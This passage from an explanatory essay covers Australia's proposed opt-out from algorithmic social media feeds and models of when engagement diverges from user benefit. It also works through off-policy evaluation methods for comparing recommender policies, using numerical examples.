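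Much depends on how platforms present the choice. Most of the experts in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* would have preferred personalised recommendations to be off until a user asks for them, though they expected the companies to react fiercely. Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering at Monash University, worried that social media had accustomed people to accepting the default.

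An expert in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* made a similar point about defaults and added that platforms would keep profiling people who opt out. The profiles have no effect on a feed that doesn't use them, but a user who returns to the ranked feed won't start with a blank profile.

Users also can't easily tell whether a platform respects their choice, a problem Catherine Page Jeffery of the University of Sydney raised in ABC Color's *Desconectar el algoritmo* (2026). Strict time order would help, since anyone can check whether each post is older than the one above it, although missing posts are harder to spot. The regulator could check more thoroughly with test accounts. DIGI, a lobby group for technology companies, objects that the law's powers to use fake accounts raise serious privacy issues.

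Even with full compliance, comparing people who switch with people who don't would be a poor guide to the effect of switching. Those who leave the ranked feed may be the ones who already dislike it or want to spend less time online. A platform could get around this by sending the notification to a random half of its users a month early. Suppose 10% of the early group switch, nobody in the other group can yet do so, and average use in the early group is 0.6 minutes a day lower. If the notification affects use only by making people switch, then

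effect per person who switched = −0.6 / 0.10 = −6 minutes a day

This would be a fair estimate for people who switch when asked, but it wouldn't apply to everyone else.

### The European option

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer, for each recommender system, at least one version that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests.

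A platform could comply with Australia's proposal by offering a chronological feed of followed accounts. It could also comply by offering a list of the most popular posts in the country, which would still rank by engagement, but everyone's rather than the user's own. A user who chose that list could avoid personalisation and still get the posts that provoke the most comments.

| | Meta's 2020 experiment | Australia's law | EU's Digital Services Act |
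|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative feed | Newest posts first | Followed accounts, order not yet settled | Any feed that doesn't use profiling |
| Who gets it | Users whom the researchers assigned to it | Users who choose it when the platform asks | Users who find the option and choose it |
| Does comparing the two groups isolate the effect of the feed? | Yes, for the participants | No, because users select themselves | No, because users select themselves |

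The Straits Times describes Australia's plan as going further than the European rule, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. Analysts told the newspaper that companies had weakened that rule by making the option hard to find. A compulsory notification would close that loophole, though its wording could create another.

The European law is broader in a different respect. Risks to democracy and elections are central to the Digital Services Act, but the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) doubted that the Australian draft would cover them in practice. Letting users choose their feed does little about such risks, because users who opt out of recommendations are still affected by people who don't.

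### Mosseri's figures

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, criticised the Australian plan at a press briefing two days after the draft appeared. He said engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people turn ranking off, and satisfaction scores drop sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He also said a chronological feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers".

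Constantin cites no data for either figure. "As much as 50%" is a maximum, and it's unclear which behaviours it counts, over what period, or whether Instagram assigned people to the feed or they chose it. The 2020 experiment supports the direction of the engagement claim, since people with a chronological Instagram feed used the app substantially less.

Much less public evidence supports the claim about satisfaction. The closest comparison is the 2023 audit of Twitter, where users only slightly preferred the engagement timeline. The gap could be larger on Instagram, which is a different product. Meta could settle the question by publishing the survey wording, the number of answers and the results of a randomised test.

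Constantin argues that Mosseri's warning describes the outcome Australia wants, because legislators regard time on the platform as the harm. Hutchinson asks whether a fall in engagement would be bad for anyone except the platforms. This is a fair reply to the figure on engagement, since someone who sees all their friends' photos in ten minutes and puts the phone away may well be better off. But someone who gives up after scrolling past forty adverts for shoes also spends less time on Instagram. Constantin claims that Mosseri isn't arguing that users are worse off, but this overlooks what he said about satisfaction, which is a serious objection to the plan if true.

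### What time order rewards

Mosseri's point about brands follows from simple arithmetic. If account *i* posts *r*ᵢ times a day and a user reads the newest posts at arbitrary times, then

share of the feed from account *i* = *r*ᵢ / (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₖ)

where *k* is the number of accounts the user follows. Suppose someone follows 50 friends who each post once a week and 10 brands that each post five times a day. The friends produce about 7 posts a day and the brands 50, so friends make up 12.5% of the feed. A user who reads 20 posts a day will see two or three from friends and miss the other four or five.

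Constantin replies that Instagram created this problem because its ranked feed rewarded professional accounts for posting so often. That may explain the current volume of posts, but a chronological feed rewards frequency even more directly. An account that doubles its output nearly doubles its share of the feed, regardless of how interesting its posts are.

In the example, limiting each account to one post a day would raise the friends' share to about 42%. But someone has to choose the limit, and the company could adjust it to suit its own interests. Each fix like this also gives up some of the simplicity that made time order attractive as a baseline.

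Chronological order is hard to tune, which is an advantage when outsiders don't trust the company. For example, it has no weight on comments that engineers could quietly raise. Even with a fixed sorting rule, the company still influences the feed by suggesting whom to follow, and the accounts someone already follows may partly reflect years of ranking.

Outperforming a chronological feed is also a small achievement if that feed is full of shoe adverts. A ranking policy could be far better than that and still be worse than one the company rejected for reducing sessions. The comparison with time order is mainly useful for finding out whether ranking has become harmful.

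### When everyone switches

The 2020 experiment moved some users to a chronological feed, but nearly everyone who wrote posts still had an audience that mostly saw ranked feeds, so creators had little reason to adapt. Suppose a brand has 100,000 followers, and 1,000 of them are in the test. If it doubles its posts, it can nearly double its views among those 1,000, but this adds at most about 1% to its total views. If all its followers had chronological feeds, doubling its posts could nearly double the total.

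Other brands would have the same incentive. In the example with 50 friends and 10 brands, if every brand doubled its output, the friends' share would fall from 12.5% to under 7%. A small test would therefore make a chronological feed look less crowded than it would become.

The error could also be in the opposite direction. Political parties told Facebook that its ranking had pushed them towards harsher posts. If every feed were chronological, the parties might write fewer attacks, a benefit that would not appear in a small test. The 2020 results don't show which error is larger.

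A ranked feed can also change during a test, because it learns from what users do. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities told people to go to sleep. During the campaign week, users who got the campaign used the platform 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall than a control group. Their use stayed higher for several weeks afterwards.

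Luo and colleagues suggest that the ranking had shown some users too few celebrity videos for them to discover that they liked them. The campaign produced the missing data, and the system then recommended more such videos. They describe this as better matching, though it probably didn't improve users' sleep.

The experiment didn't test a chronological feed, so its percentages don't apply to one, but the same mechanism may still affect Australians who try the alternative feed and then go back. While the ranking is off, they will react to posts it would not have shown them. If the platform trains on those reactions, the ranked feed will have changed by the time they return. A before-and-after comparison would then mix the effect of the chronological feed with the effect of retraining the ranking.

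Assigning each community to a single feed would bring a test closer to a full switch to chronological feeds, because most of a person's friends and local businesses would then have the same feed. The test would need many communities to give a precise answer. Even if all of Australia switched, creators with a worldwide audience would still make posts mainly for ranked feeds.

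## Models of when engagement and user benefit diverge

An A/B test can miss changes in what creators post, and the company running it seldom has a precise measure of what users gain. Mathematical models avoid both problems because the modeler specifies what users want and how creators respond. The results then depend on those assumptions, so it helps to identify which one affects each model's results most. In all four models here, the true objective is the user's benefit, which economists call utility.

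### Popular items and rare tastes

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that recommends two items on each visit. The user takes one of them or does something else, whichever is worth most at that moment. Engagement is the probability that the user takes a recommended item, and benefit is the value of whatever the user chose.

Popular items have the same average value for everyone. Niche items are worth −1 to most people but a great deal to a small share of users, *f*. Their value to these fans is (1 − *f*)/*f*, which makes the average over all users exactly zero, the same as the average value of doing something else. Every option's value also varies at random from visit to visit. If the two recommended items have average values *a* and *b*, then

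engagement = (eᵃ + eᵇ) / (1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

average benefit = ln(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

Let popular items have a value of 1, and let one user in 1,000 be a fan, for whom niche items are worth 999.

| | Engagement, two popular items | Engagement, one of each | Benefit, two popular items | Benefit, one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 84.5% | 75.5% | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Fan | 84.5% | 100% | 1.86 | 999 |

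The platform doesn't know who the fans are and can find out only by showing people niche items. On a single visit, replacing a popular item with a niche one lowers engagement by about 9 percentage points for each ordinary user and raises it by about 15.5 points for each fan. Because there are 999 ordinary users for every fan, the replacement lowers engagement overall.

A more patient platform could stop showing niche items to people who ignore them, and Besbes and colleagues propose a policy that does this. When fans are very rare, the policy stops showing a user the niche item the first time they pass over it, which takes 1.1 visits on average for an ordinary user. Suppose each visit counts for 1% less than the one before, so a user's visits add up to a weight of 100. Among 1,000 users, one of them a fan, searching for the fan loses about 98 engaged visits from ordinary users and gains about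 16 from the fan. Total engagement falls by 0.1%, from about 84,460 to 84,380, so showing only popular items is still better for engagement.

Total benefit, however, rises by 53%, from about 186,200 to 285,400. A platform that shows only popular items therefore provides 35% less benefit than the search policy would. Besbes and colleagues get nearly the same figures, −0.12% for engagement and +53.4% for benefit, in the limit as the share of fans approaches zero. In this example, the conflict would disappear if fans made up more than about one user in 160, because searching for them would then raise engagement too.

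The large loss comes from the value of 999. For one user on one visit, engagement and benefit always rise together, since the two formulas imply that

engagement = 1 − e^(−benefit)

But engagement can't exceed 100%, so a fan who gets a benefit of 999 from a niche item adds hardly any more engagement than a fan who gets 10. The model requires the value of niche items to average zero across users, so they are worth more to each fan when fans are rarer. If they were worth only 10 to the fan in this example, the search would raise total benefit by about 0.2% instead of 53%. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smooth range of values that the platform didn't know in advance. They again found large losses of benefit for tiny gains in engagement when few users liked niche items, but these simulations also kept the average at zero.

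An A/B test against a deployed policy that shows only popular items would make the search policy look worse than it is. The search policy lowers engagement mostly on users' first visits, so a short test exaggerates the drop. If visits add up to a weight of 10 instead of 100, engagement falls by 1.2%. The test would also probably miss the benefit, because a survey with 2,000 answers per group would reach about two fans, too few to change the average much. The company can't identify the fans from its logs either, because the deployed policy never showed anyone a niche item.

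### An impulsive and a reflective self

Users in that model always choose what is best for them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop this assumption. They compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips that a guest keeps eating from while hoping the host will take it away. The platform in their model aims to benefit users but can observe only how long they stay.

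Each user has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item and gives up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability *p* the item appeals to it, and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the moreishness of the content. On average,

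items per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit per session = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the reflective self wanted, and the second covers the part it didn't. If the expected benefit is negative, the user doesn't open the app.

Two candidate policies can look identical in the data. Here *v* is 2 and *W* is 1:

| | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Benefit per session |
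|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed policy | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Candidate that holds interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Candidate with more moreish content | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

Both candidates lengthen sessions by 60%, so an A/B test that measures only session length can't distinguish them. If the platform kept making its content more moreish, a long series of tests would appear successful as sessions grew to 10 items, at which point the benefit is zero. Making the content any more moreish would cause users to quit altogether.

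Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the policy with the most engagement isn't the best one for users, it must either show more moreish content, which tempts people to keep scrolling on impulse, or hold their interest for longer with less valuable items. The second can happen even when people don't act on impulse, for example when a ten-part series replaces one short repair video.

Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. If *p* is never above α, and *v* is always within β of a typical value *v*₀, then choosing the policy with the most engagement costs users at most

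2β*T* + α(*v*₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where *T* is the number of items per session under the policy that is best for them. If α and β are both 0.05, *v*₀ is 2 and *T* is 5, users can lose at most 0.6 out of a benefit of about 5. If α is 0.75, the limit is above 6, which guarantees nothing. The proof requires only that one policy produce longer sessions than the other. The same limit therefore applies to a candidate that produces longer sessions than the deployed policy, with *T* measured under the deployed policy.

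Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, even for the reflective self. If *v* rises steadily from 2 to 3 as *p* rises from 0 to 1, the benefit grows until sessions reach about 6.2 items, then shrinks to zero at about 14.5. A team that kept launching changes that raised engagement would help users at first and harm them later, but its test results would look much the same throughout.

The number of people who keep coming back is better evidence than session length. Suppose *W* varies uniformly between 0.5 and 2 across users, because some have better alternatives to using the app than others. All of them would visit under the deployed policy, but the half with *W* above 1.25 would stay away under the moreish candidate. The rest would each view 8 items instead of 5. An analyst who counted only people who opened the app would report a 60% gain, although the number of items viewed per person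 assigned to the candidate had fallen by 20%.

In the model, users leave as soon as visits stop being worthwhile, because they know what a visit will be worth to them. Real users may need months to decide that an app is a waste of time, in which case a test of a few weeks would record longer sessions and few departures. A holdout could reveal the later losses. The model also leaves out habits, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge may play a major role in overuse.

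### Faithful, noisy and easily gamed behaviours

Platforms record many behaviours besides session length and must decide how to weight them. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) describe each behaviour by three properties. Value-faithfulness is how much more likely users are to perform the behaviour on the better of two items than on the worse. Noise is the variance of the platform's prediction of the behaviour. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for producers (the people and companies who make posts) to provoke the behaviour without improving the item.

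In the model, two producers compete for one user, who benefits if the better item ranks first. The best weights for the user are proportional to a simple ratio:

weight on a behaviour ∝ value-faithfulness / variance

Suppose that saving a post has a faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.36, while clicking on it has a faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04. The ratios of faithfulness to variance are 1.67 and 5, so a click should get three times the weight of a save, despite being only a third as faithful. These weights rank the better item first 84% of the time, compared with 78% for weights proportional to faithfulness alone. A platform that cares about its users may therefore have a good reason to rely on clicks if it has too little data to predict more meaningful behaviours.

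Strategy-robustness does not affect which weights are best for users, which is surprising given the complaints Facebook received from publishers and political parties. In the model, both producers find it equally hard to game the ranking, so they put equal effort into it and their efforts cancel out. The better item ranks first as often as it would without gaming, and only the producers lose, because they waste their effort. This result depends on gaming being equally hard for both producers and on it leaving the item's value unchanged. If the producer of the worse item could provoke clicks more easily, or if adding an insult to attract comments made a post less worth reading, users would lose as well.

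Milli and colleagues applied their rule to a dataset of about 70 million URLs that people had shared publicly on Facebook. The dataset includes counts of six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sad and angry. The experiment ranked a much smaller set, the URLs with at least 100,000 views in a given month of 2017, though these accounted for 90% of that month's URL views.

To measure value, they assumed that a love reaction was worth 1 to the user and valued every other reaction by its correlation with love reactions. This is a simpler version of the anchor in the 2021 Twitter study. They estimated weights from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's URLs, giving every user the same ranking.

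The rule gave the most weight to love and wow, whereas weighting reactions by faithfulness alone would have favoured love and like. By the researchers' measure, the rule's weights produced more value than the faithfulness-only weights or Facebook's fivefold weighting of emoji reactions. The rule's top URLs also contained less misinformation and came from higher-quality sites.

The drop in misinformation is encouraging because the rule wasn't designed to reduce it. The drop is also slightly surprising, since wow reactions were more common on misinformation, but a lower weight on anger may explain it.

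The gain in value is less convincing. People may love a touching story that isn't true, and Milli and colleagues judged Facebook's weights by a definition of value that Facebook hadn't used. They also reordered URLs that Facebook's deployed policy had already spread widely. No users saw the new rankings, so neither readers nor publishers could react to them.

An A/B test could show how readers react, provided it measured their benefit by something other than the reactions in the formula. Gaming by producers is much harder to test. If a company applied new weights to a random half of producers, that half would still compete with the other half in the same feeds, so each group's results would depend on what the other did. Milli and colleagues warn that such a test could also interfere with the tests the company runs on users.

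### When creators respond to the ranking

*Choosing the Right Weights* treats an item's value as fixed, but creators can decide how good to make a post. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) let creators choose both a post's quality and how many tricks to use, such as a misleading headline. Both raise engagement. Tricks do so with less effort, but they make the post worse for users. Users read a post only if it is at least as good for them as doing something else, and some tolerate tricks better than others.

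In one version of the model,

engagement = quality + tricks

user's benefit = quality − tricks/*t* + 1

where *t* is the user's tolerance. Each unit of quality costs the creator 1, tricks are free, and a creator whose post reaches every user earns 1.

A simple example has two creators, with one post each, and two equally large groups of users. One group has almost no tolerance for tricks, and the other has a tolerance *t* of 0.5. Post A has a quality of 0.8 and no tricks, while post B has a quality of 0.5 and a trick level of 0.4. A policy that ranks by quality shows post A to everyone. A policy that ranks by engagement shows post A to the less tolerant group and post B to the more tolerant one. The more tolerant users still find post B worth reading, but they would have preferred post A.

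| Average engagement | Ranking by engagement | Ranking by quality |
|---|---|---|
| With these two posts | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| After creators adapt | 0.41 | 0.67 |

In an A/B test with these posts, ranking by engagement would produce 6% more engagement than ranking by quality. But once both creators have settled on their best strategies, it produces 38% less.

When the platform ranks by quality, the higher-quality post wins every user, so creators are willing to spend up to 1 on quality. When it ranks by engagement, a post with enough tricks to win the tolerant group drives the other group away. Each creator therefore aims at only one group and never spends more than 0.5 on quality. A quarter of the time, both creators aim at the tolerant group, and the other users find nothing worth reading.

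Immorlica and colleagues prove that this reversal can occur when there are many groups of users, and their simulations suggest that two groups are enough. It cannot occur when all users have the same tolerance, because ranking by engagement then produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality.

Even when all users have the same tolerance for tricks, recommending posts by engagement can leave them worse off than recommending posts at random. If tricks take no effort, creators who compete for engagement add them until posts are barely worth reading. Random recommendation gives creators no reason to add tricks or improve quality, so users get the modest benefit of a post that took no effort. When users differ in tolerance, either policy can be better for them. A chronological feed differs from random recommendation because it rewards creators for posting often.

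The model also suggests that publishing a ranking formula could raise the quality of what users read, even if it makes the formula easier to game, as many people worry. When users are all alike, average quality falls as tricks take more effort, because creators still need tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. This argument applies less well to systems that detect rule-breaking, which X kept secret, because the model has no posts that the platform would want to remove.

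There is little evidence for the model so far. It implies that better posts tend to contain more tricks. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on tweets that 1,730 participants had rated, using the number of likes to measure quality and the author's anger to measure tricks. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 for tweets from the engagement-based feed. Since likes are a form of engagement, this may show only that angry tweets get more likes.

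An A/B test would miss the reversal, since creators have little reason to adapt to a small test. A holdout can reveal that users are slowly leaving, but it would miss the reversal too, because creators adapt to the new policy after launch and people in the holdout also get the adapted posts. Engagement would fall in both groups, and the company might blame the drop on a competitor.

Platforms can't observe quality directly, so they can't rank by it exactly as in the model. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that even a rough version, using occasional user feedback, might be worth trying.

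### Are stated preferences any better?

Feedback is useful only if people's answers are a better guide to their benefit than their behaviour is, which is open to doubt. A man may tell a survey that he wants documentaries because he would like to be someone who watches them, then enjoy an evening of football clips. His viewing may be the better evidence, since he gave up an evening for it and gave up nothing to answer the survey. Surveys also face the same wording and response bias problems as YouTube's. Ranking by stated preference may also show people fewer posts from political opponents, as it did in the 2023 Twitter audit.

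The two-selves model doesn't resolve this dispute, because Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. In the example, the moreish candidate reduced the benefit from 5 to 2 because the user viewed three unwanted items, each of which subtracted 1. If the impulsive self's enjoyment of each item added 1 back, the benefit would stay at 5 and the longer session would do no harm. Whether that enjoyment should count depends on what is good for people, which can't be determined from data on session lengths.

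Some evidence suggests that people benefit less from social media than their behaviour implies. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced people to stop using it. These people appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier.

A platform can also use both kinds of evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when engagement is a good guide, rather than to rank content. If changes that raise engagement also tend to raise satisfaction, the platform can make full use of its behavioural data. If they tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely on engagement less. This can work even with imperfect surveys, as long as their errors differ from those in engagement.

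Within a single policy, if satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform can also ask people how long they wanted to stay. In the example, users wanted 5 items and viewed 8, which implies a moreishness of 0.75. But minimising unwanted use would be a mistake, since people who never open the app have no unwanted use.

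Researchers can infer what users want from what they do when the reflective self has a chance to decide, rather than from what they say. If many users leave as soon as a break reminder appears, they probably didn't want much of the preceding session. If autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences still depend on a guess about which self was in control, since users may also leave because the reminder spoiled a session they were enjoying.

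The dispute matters less for rare tastes. In the popular-and-niche model, people choose the item they value most, and the only problem is that a click doesn't record how much they value it. A survey with ratings from one to five wouldn't solve that problem, because a fan can give at most five stars, however much they value the item.

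## Estimating a candidate's advantage over the deployed policy

Off-policy evaluation lets the company use people's recorded reactions to estimate how a candidate would perform before any user sees its recommendations. It works for items that the deployed policy shows at least occasionally, which excludes the niche items in the model of rare tastes. Its basic tool is importance weighting, which YouTube used to train a recommender.

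### Reweighting the log

Suppose the deployed policy shows item A with probability 0.8 and item B with probability 0.2, while a candidate would show each half the time. If *r*(*a*) is the click rate of item *a*, and *c*(*a*) is the probability that the candidate shows it, then

candidate's clicks per impression = Σ *c*(*a*) × *r*(*a*)

The log contains the items in different proportions, because the deployed policy showed each with probability *d*(*a*). Multiplying and dividing by *d*(*a*) leaves the sum unchanged:

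Σ *c*(*a*) × *r*(*a*) = Σ *d*(*a*) × [*c*(*a*)/*d*(*a*)] × *r*(*a*)

The right-hand side is an average over the deployed policy's own impressions, with each outcome multiplied by *c*/*d*. For a log of *n* impressions with outcomes *y*ᵢ (1 for a click, 0 otherwise), the estimate is therefore

candidate's value ≈ (1/*n*) Σ (*c*ᵢ/*d*ᵢ) × *y*ᵢ

In a real feed both probabilities depend on the user, so *c*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ are the probabilities for that user at that moment.

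| | Item A | Item B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Weight, *c*/*d* | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | |
| Weighted clicks | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| Weight minus one | −0.375 | +1.5 | |
| Contribution to the difference | −30 | +45 | +15 |

The deployed policy averages 0.110 clicks per impression and the candidate's estimated average is 0.125, a difference of 0.015. The candidate moves 30% of impressions from A to B, where the click rate is five percentage points higher, and 0.30 × 0.05 gives the same 0.015.

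### Estimating the difference directly

A company deciding whether to launch mainly needs the difference between the two policies, as Jeunen and Ustimenko point out in *Δ-OPE* (2024). Subtracting the deployed policy's average from the candidate's estimate gives

difference ≈ (1/*n*) Σ (*c*ᵢ/*d*ᵢ − 1) × *y*ᵢ

This estimate has a standard error of about 0.009, compared with 0.014 for the candidate's value alone. That may seem odd, since a difference between two independent averages is noisier than either of them. But these two averages come from the same clicks. If B happens to get one more click, the candidate's total rises by 2.5 and the deployed policy's by 1, so the difference changes by only 1.5. The variance per impression is

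variance of the difference = 0.203 + 0.098 − 2 × 0.111 ≈ 0.079

where the first two terms are the variances for the candidate and the deployed policy, and 0.111 is their covariance, which measures how much they vary together. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives 0.009. With separate logs of 1,000 impressions for each policy, the covariance would be zero and the standard error would be 0.017. If the policies were identical, every weight in the difference formula would be zero, and so would the standard error.

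Even so, the log isn't enough to conclude that the candidate is better. The 95% interval runs from about −0.002 to +0.032, and if B had received 20 clicks instead of 30, the estimated difference would be zero. The company would need about 1,350 impressions for the interval to exclude zero, assuming the estimate stayed the same.

Companies sometimes collect logs with a more random policy than the one most users get. Jeunen and Ustimenko's formula also covers this case if the weight is changed to (*c* − *d*)/ℓ, where ℓ is the probability under the policy that produced the log. They used it to train a policy for a short-video platform, choosing the one with the highest lower bound on its estimated advantage over the deployed policy. In a two-week live test with 14.8 million users, the reward that the policy was trained to increase rose by between 0.14% and 0.32%. Any effect on retention, the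 tendency of users to keep coming back, was too small to detect, with an interval from −0.04% to +0.06%.

### When the log isn't enough

Importance weighting gives the wrong estimate when the candidate would show items that the deployed policy never showed. Suppose another candidate shows A half the time, B 30% of the time and a new item C 20% of the time. C has no impressions to reweight, so the estimate is 0.095, which comes entirely from clicks on A and B. That is below the deployed policy's 0.110, but the candidate is better if C's click rate is above 7.5%. Averaging the weights over the log can reveal the problem, since the average should be 1 and here it is 0.8.

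The company can learn C's click rate only by showing C to someone. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies which probabilities of showing each item would make later estimates most accurate. For the original candidate and the click rates above, showing A about 45% of the time and B 55% would be most accurate, reducing the standard error of the candidate's value from 0.014 to 0.010. Here the change would also increase clicks. Usually, though, a deployed policy gives an item a low probability because it predicts that people won't like it, so showing the item more to get better data makes users' feeds worse.

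A single click on a rarely shown item can also distort the estimate. If the deployed policy shows an item once in 1,000 impressions and the candidate would show it half the time, each logged impression of that item gets a weight of 500. In a log of 1,000 impressions the item appears about once, and a click on that one impression adds 0.5 to the estimated click rate. The estimate would be correct on average over many such logs, but the company has only one log, and the estimate from it could be far off.

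Large weights are common in feeds because a policy chooses a whole list. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose and order ten posts out of 100, so the log will hardly ever contain the exact list that a candidate would show. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2024) avoids this problem by weighting each item separately. The weight is the chance that the user sees the item under the candidate, divided by the chance under the deployed policy. If users look at every post in first place but only 40% of posts in fifth place, and the candidate moves a post from fifth to first, each click on it counts 2.5 times.

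The shortcut assumes that only a post's position determines whether users see it, and that their reaction to it doesn't depend on the other posts in the list. Jeunen and colleagues compared daily estimates with live results during a week-long test with over 40 million users of a short-video platform. In the main feed, the correlation for the new policy was 0.91 for deliberate reactions such as likes, but only 0.17 for passive ones such as watching a video to the end. They suggest that the second assumption failed. Clicking on a video took users out of the main feed, so whether they watched one video depended on which others they saw. Even the high correlation is weak evidence, because it is based on only about a week of daily results.

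Each logged response also depends on earlier recommendations. Someone who has just watched five football clips may ignore a sixth, though they would have clicked on it after a cookery video. Reweighting the sixth impression doesn't correct for the five before it. A company could instead weight whole sequences by multiplying the ratios for every step, but the weights then become extreme. Two policies that agree on 95% of choices would make the same 100 choices in a row for only 0.6% of users. Outcomes that take months to appear are even harder to estimate this way.

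### Clipping, control variates and doubly robust estimation

Clipping caps large weights, as YouTube did. This makes the estimate less noisy but biases it. In the example, limiting weights to 2 lowers the standard error of the candidate's value from 0.014 to 0.012, but it also lowers the estimate from 0.125 to 0.110, which eliminates the gain. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) note in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* that clipping does little harm only if the candidate does badly with the items it shows much more often than the deployed policy does. But a team usually proposes a candidate because it expects the candidate to do well with those items.

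A control variate is a quantity with a known average that an analyst uses to remove noise. The weights in the difference formula average zero, so subtracting a constant β from every outcome doesn't bias the result:

difference ≈ (1/*n*) Σ (*c*ᵢ/*d*ᵢ − 1) × (*y*ᵢ − β)

Without β, the candidate looks better whenever the deployed policy happens to show B more than 200 times, because B's additional clicks have a positive weight. The best value of β here is 0.14, which lowers the standard error from 0.0089 to 0.0082, still too high to rule out an advantage of zero. Another option is to divide the candidate's estimate by the average weight. This also corrects part of the error from clipping, raising the clipped estimate from 0.110 to 0.122.

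Doubly robust estimation starts with a model's prediction of each outcome, then uses importance weighting to correct the model's errors:

candidate's value ≈ (model's prediction for the candidate) + (1/*n*) Σ (*c*ᵢ/*d*ᵢ) × (*y*ᵢ − prediction for the item shown)

Suppose the model correctly predicts a click rate of 0.10 for A but predicts 0.12 for B, when the log shows 0.15. The model alone would give the candidate a value of 0.11. B got six more clicks than predicted, each with a weight of 2.5, so the correction adds 0.015 and brings the estimate back to 0.125. The method is called doubly robust because, as *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) explains, with enough data the estimate is correct if either the outcome model or the model of the deployed policy's probabilities is correct.

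This method removes little noise, because even a perfect model can't predict which individual impressions will lead to a click. In the example, such a model would lower the standard error only from 0.0143 to 0.0137. Gilotte and colleagues make the same point about advertising, where roughly one impression in 1,000 leads to a click.

### 2018: comparing offline estimates with 39 live tests

Gilotte and colleagues worked at Criteo, an online advertising company that recommends products in banners. For each of 39 completed A/B tests, they used the deployed policy's logs to estimate how the candidate would perform, then compared the estimate with the live result. The logs covered a few hundred billion recommendations.

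Even with this much data, no clipping limit met both requirements for detecting a 1% improvement in one of the tests. The limit had to be below 100 to keep the noise low enough, but above 10²³ to guarantee a small enough bias. The researchers set it at 100 and tried to correct the bias.

| Estimate | Correlation with live results | Predicted gains that proved real | Real gains missed |
|---|---|---|---|
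| Clipped weights | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Clipped, then divided by the average weight | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| The same, within groups of similar cases | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| The same, for each case separately | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

The local corrections help because a candidate may change recommendations more for some people than for others. In one of the paper's examples, 10% of customers are registered and bring in 10 each under the deployed policy, while the rest bring in 1 each. A candidate raises the amount per registered customer to 12, so the overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. But clipping removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others. Dividing by the overall average weight then gives an estimate of 1.8 for the candidate, which wrongly places it below the deployed policy's 1.9.

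Gilotte and colleagues consider missing a real gain worse than predicting a false one, because a live test will catch a false prediction, while a company may never test an idea it rejected offline. The best method did well by that standard. But 44% of the gains it predicted did not appear in live tests, so it was useful for deciding what to test but a poor basis for deciding what to launch. The correlations are also uncertain because they come from only 39 tests.

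### 2019: Facebook's simulator

Letham and Bakshy at Facebook dealt with bias differently. They left their News Feed simulator uncorrected and used live tests to measure its error. The simulator tended to exaggerate effects, which would matter less if the team only had to rank the candidates, but it also had to know whether each one stayed within the limits on other metrics.

The team used a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings are likely to have similar results. They made the same assumption about the simulator's errors. If the simulator overstated the gain by two points at one setting and by three at a nearby one, the estimated error at a setting between them would be about two and a half points.

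In 11 searches over 10 to 20 parameters each, the team began with 20 policies tested live and 100 others tested in the simulator. For most outcomes, a model that used only the live results predicted a new policy's result hardly better than guessing the average. Adding the simulated results made the predictions useful for most outcomes and never made them worse.

In each round that followed, the model proposed 30 promising policies, and the team tested them in the simulator and ran the best 8 to 10 live. One search tuned 13 parameters with limits on three other outcomes. Engineers had already tuned the deployed policy by hand, and none of the first 20 candidates beat it while staying within the limits. After two more rounds, the search had found policies that clearly did. By then it had tested 160 policies in simulation and only 40 live.

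This kind of search makes it much easier to improve whichever metric a company chooses. If that metric is a poor proxy, further gains can also start harming users much sooner.

### 2025 and 2026: using overlap in live tests

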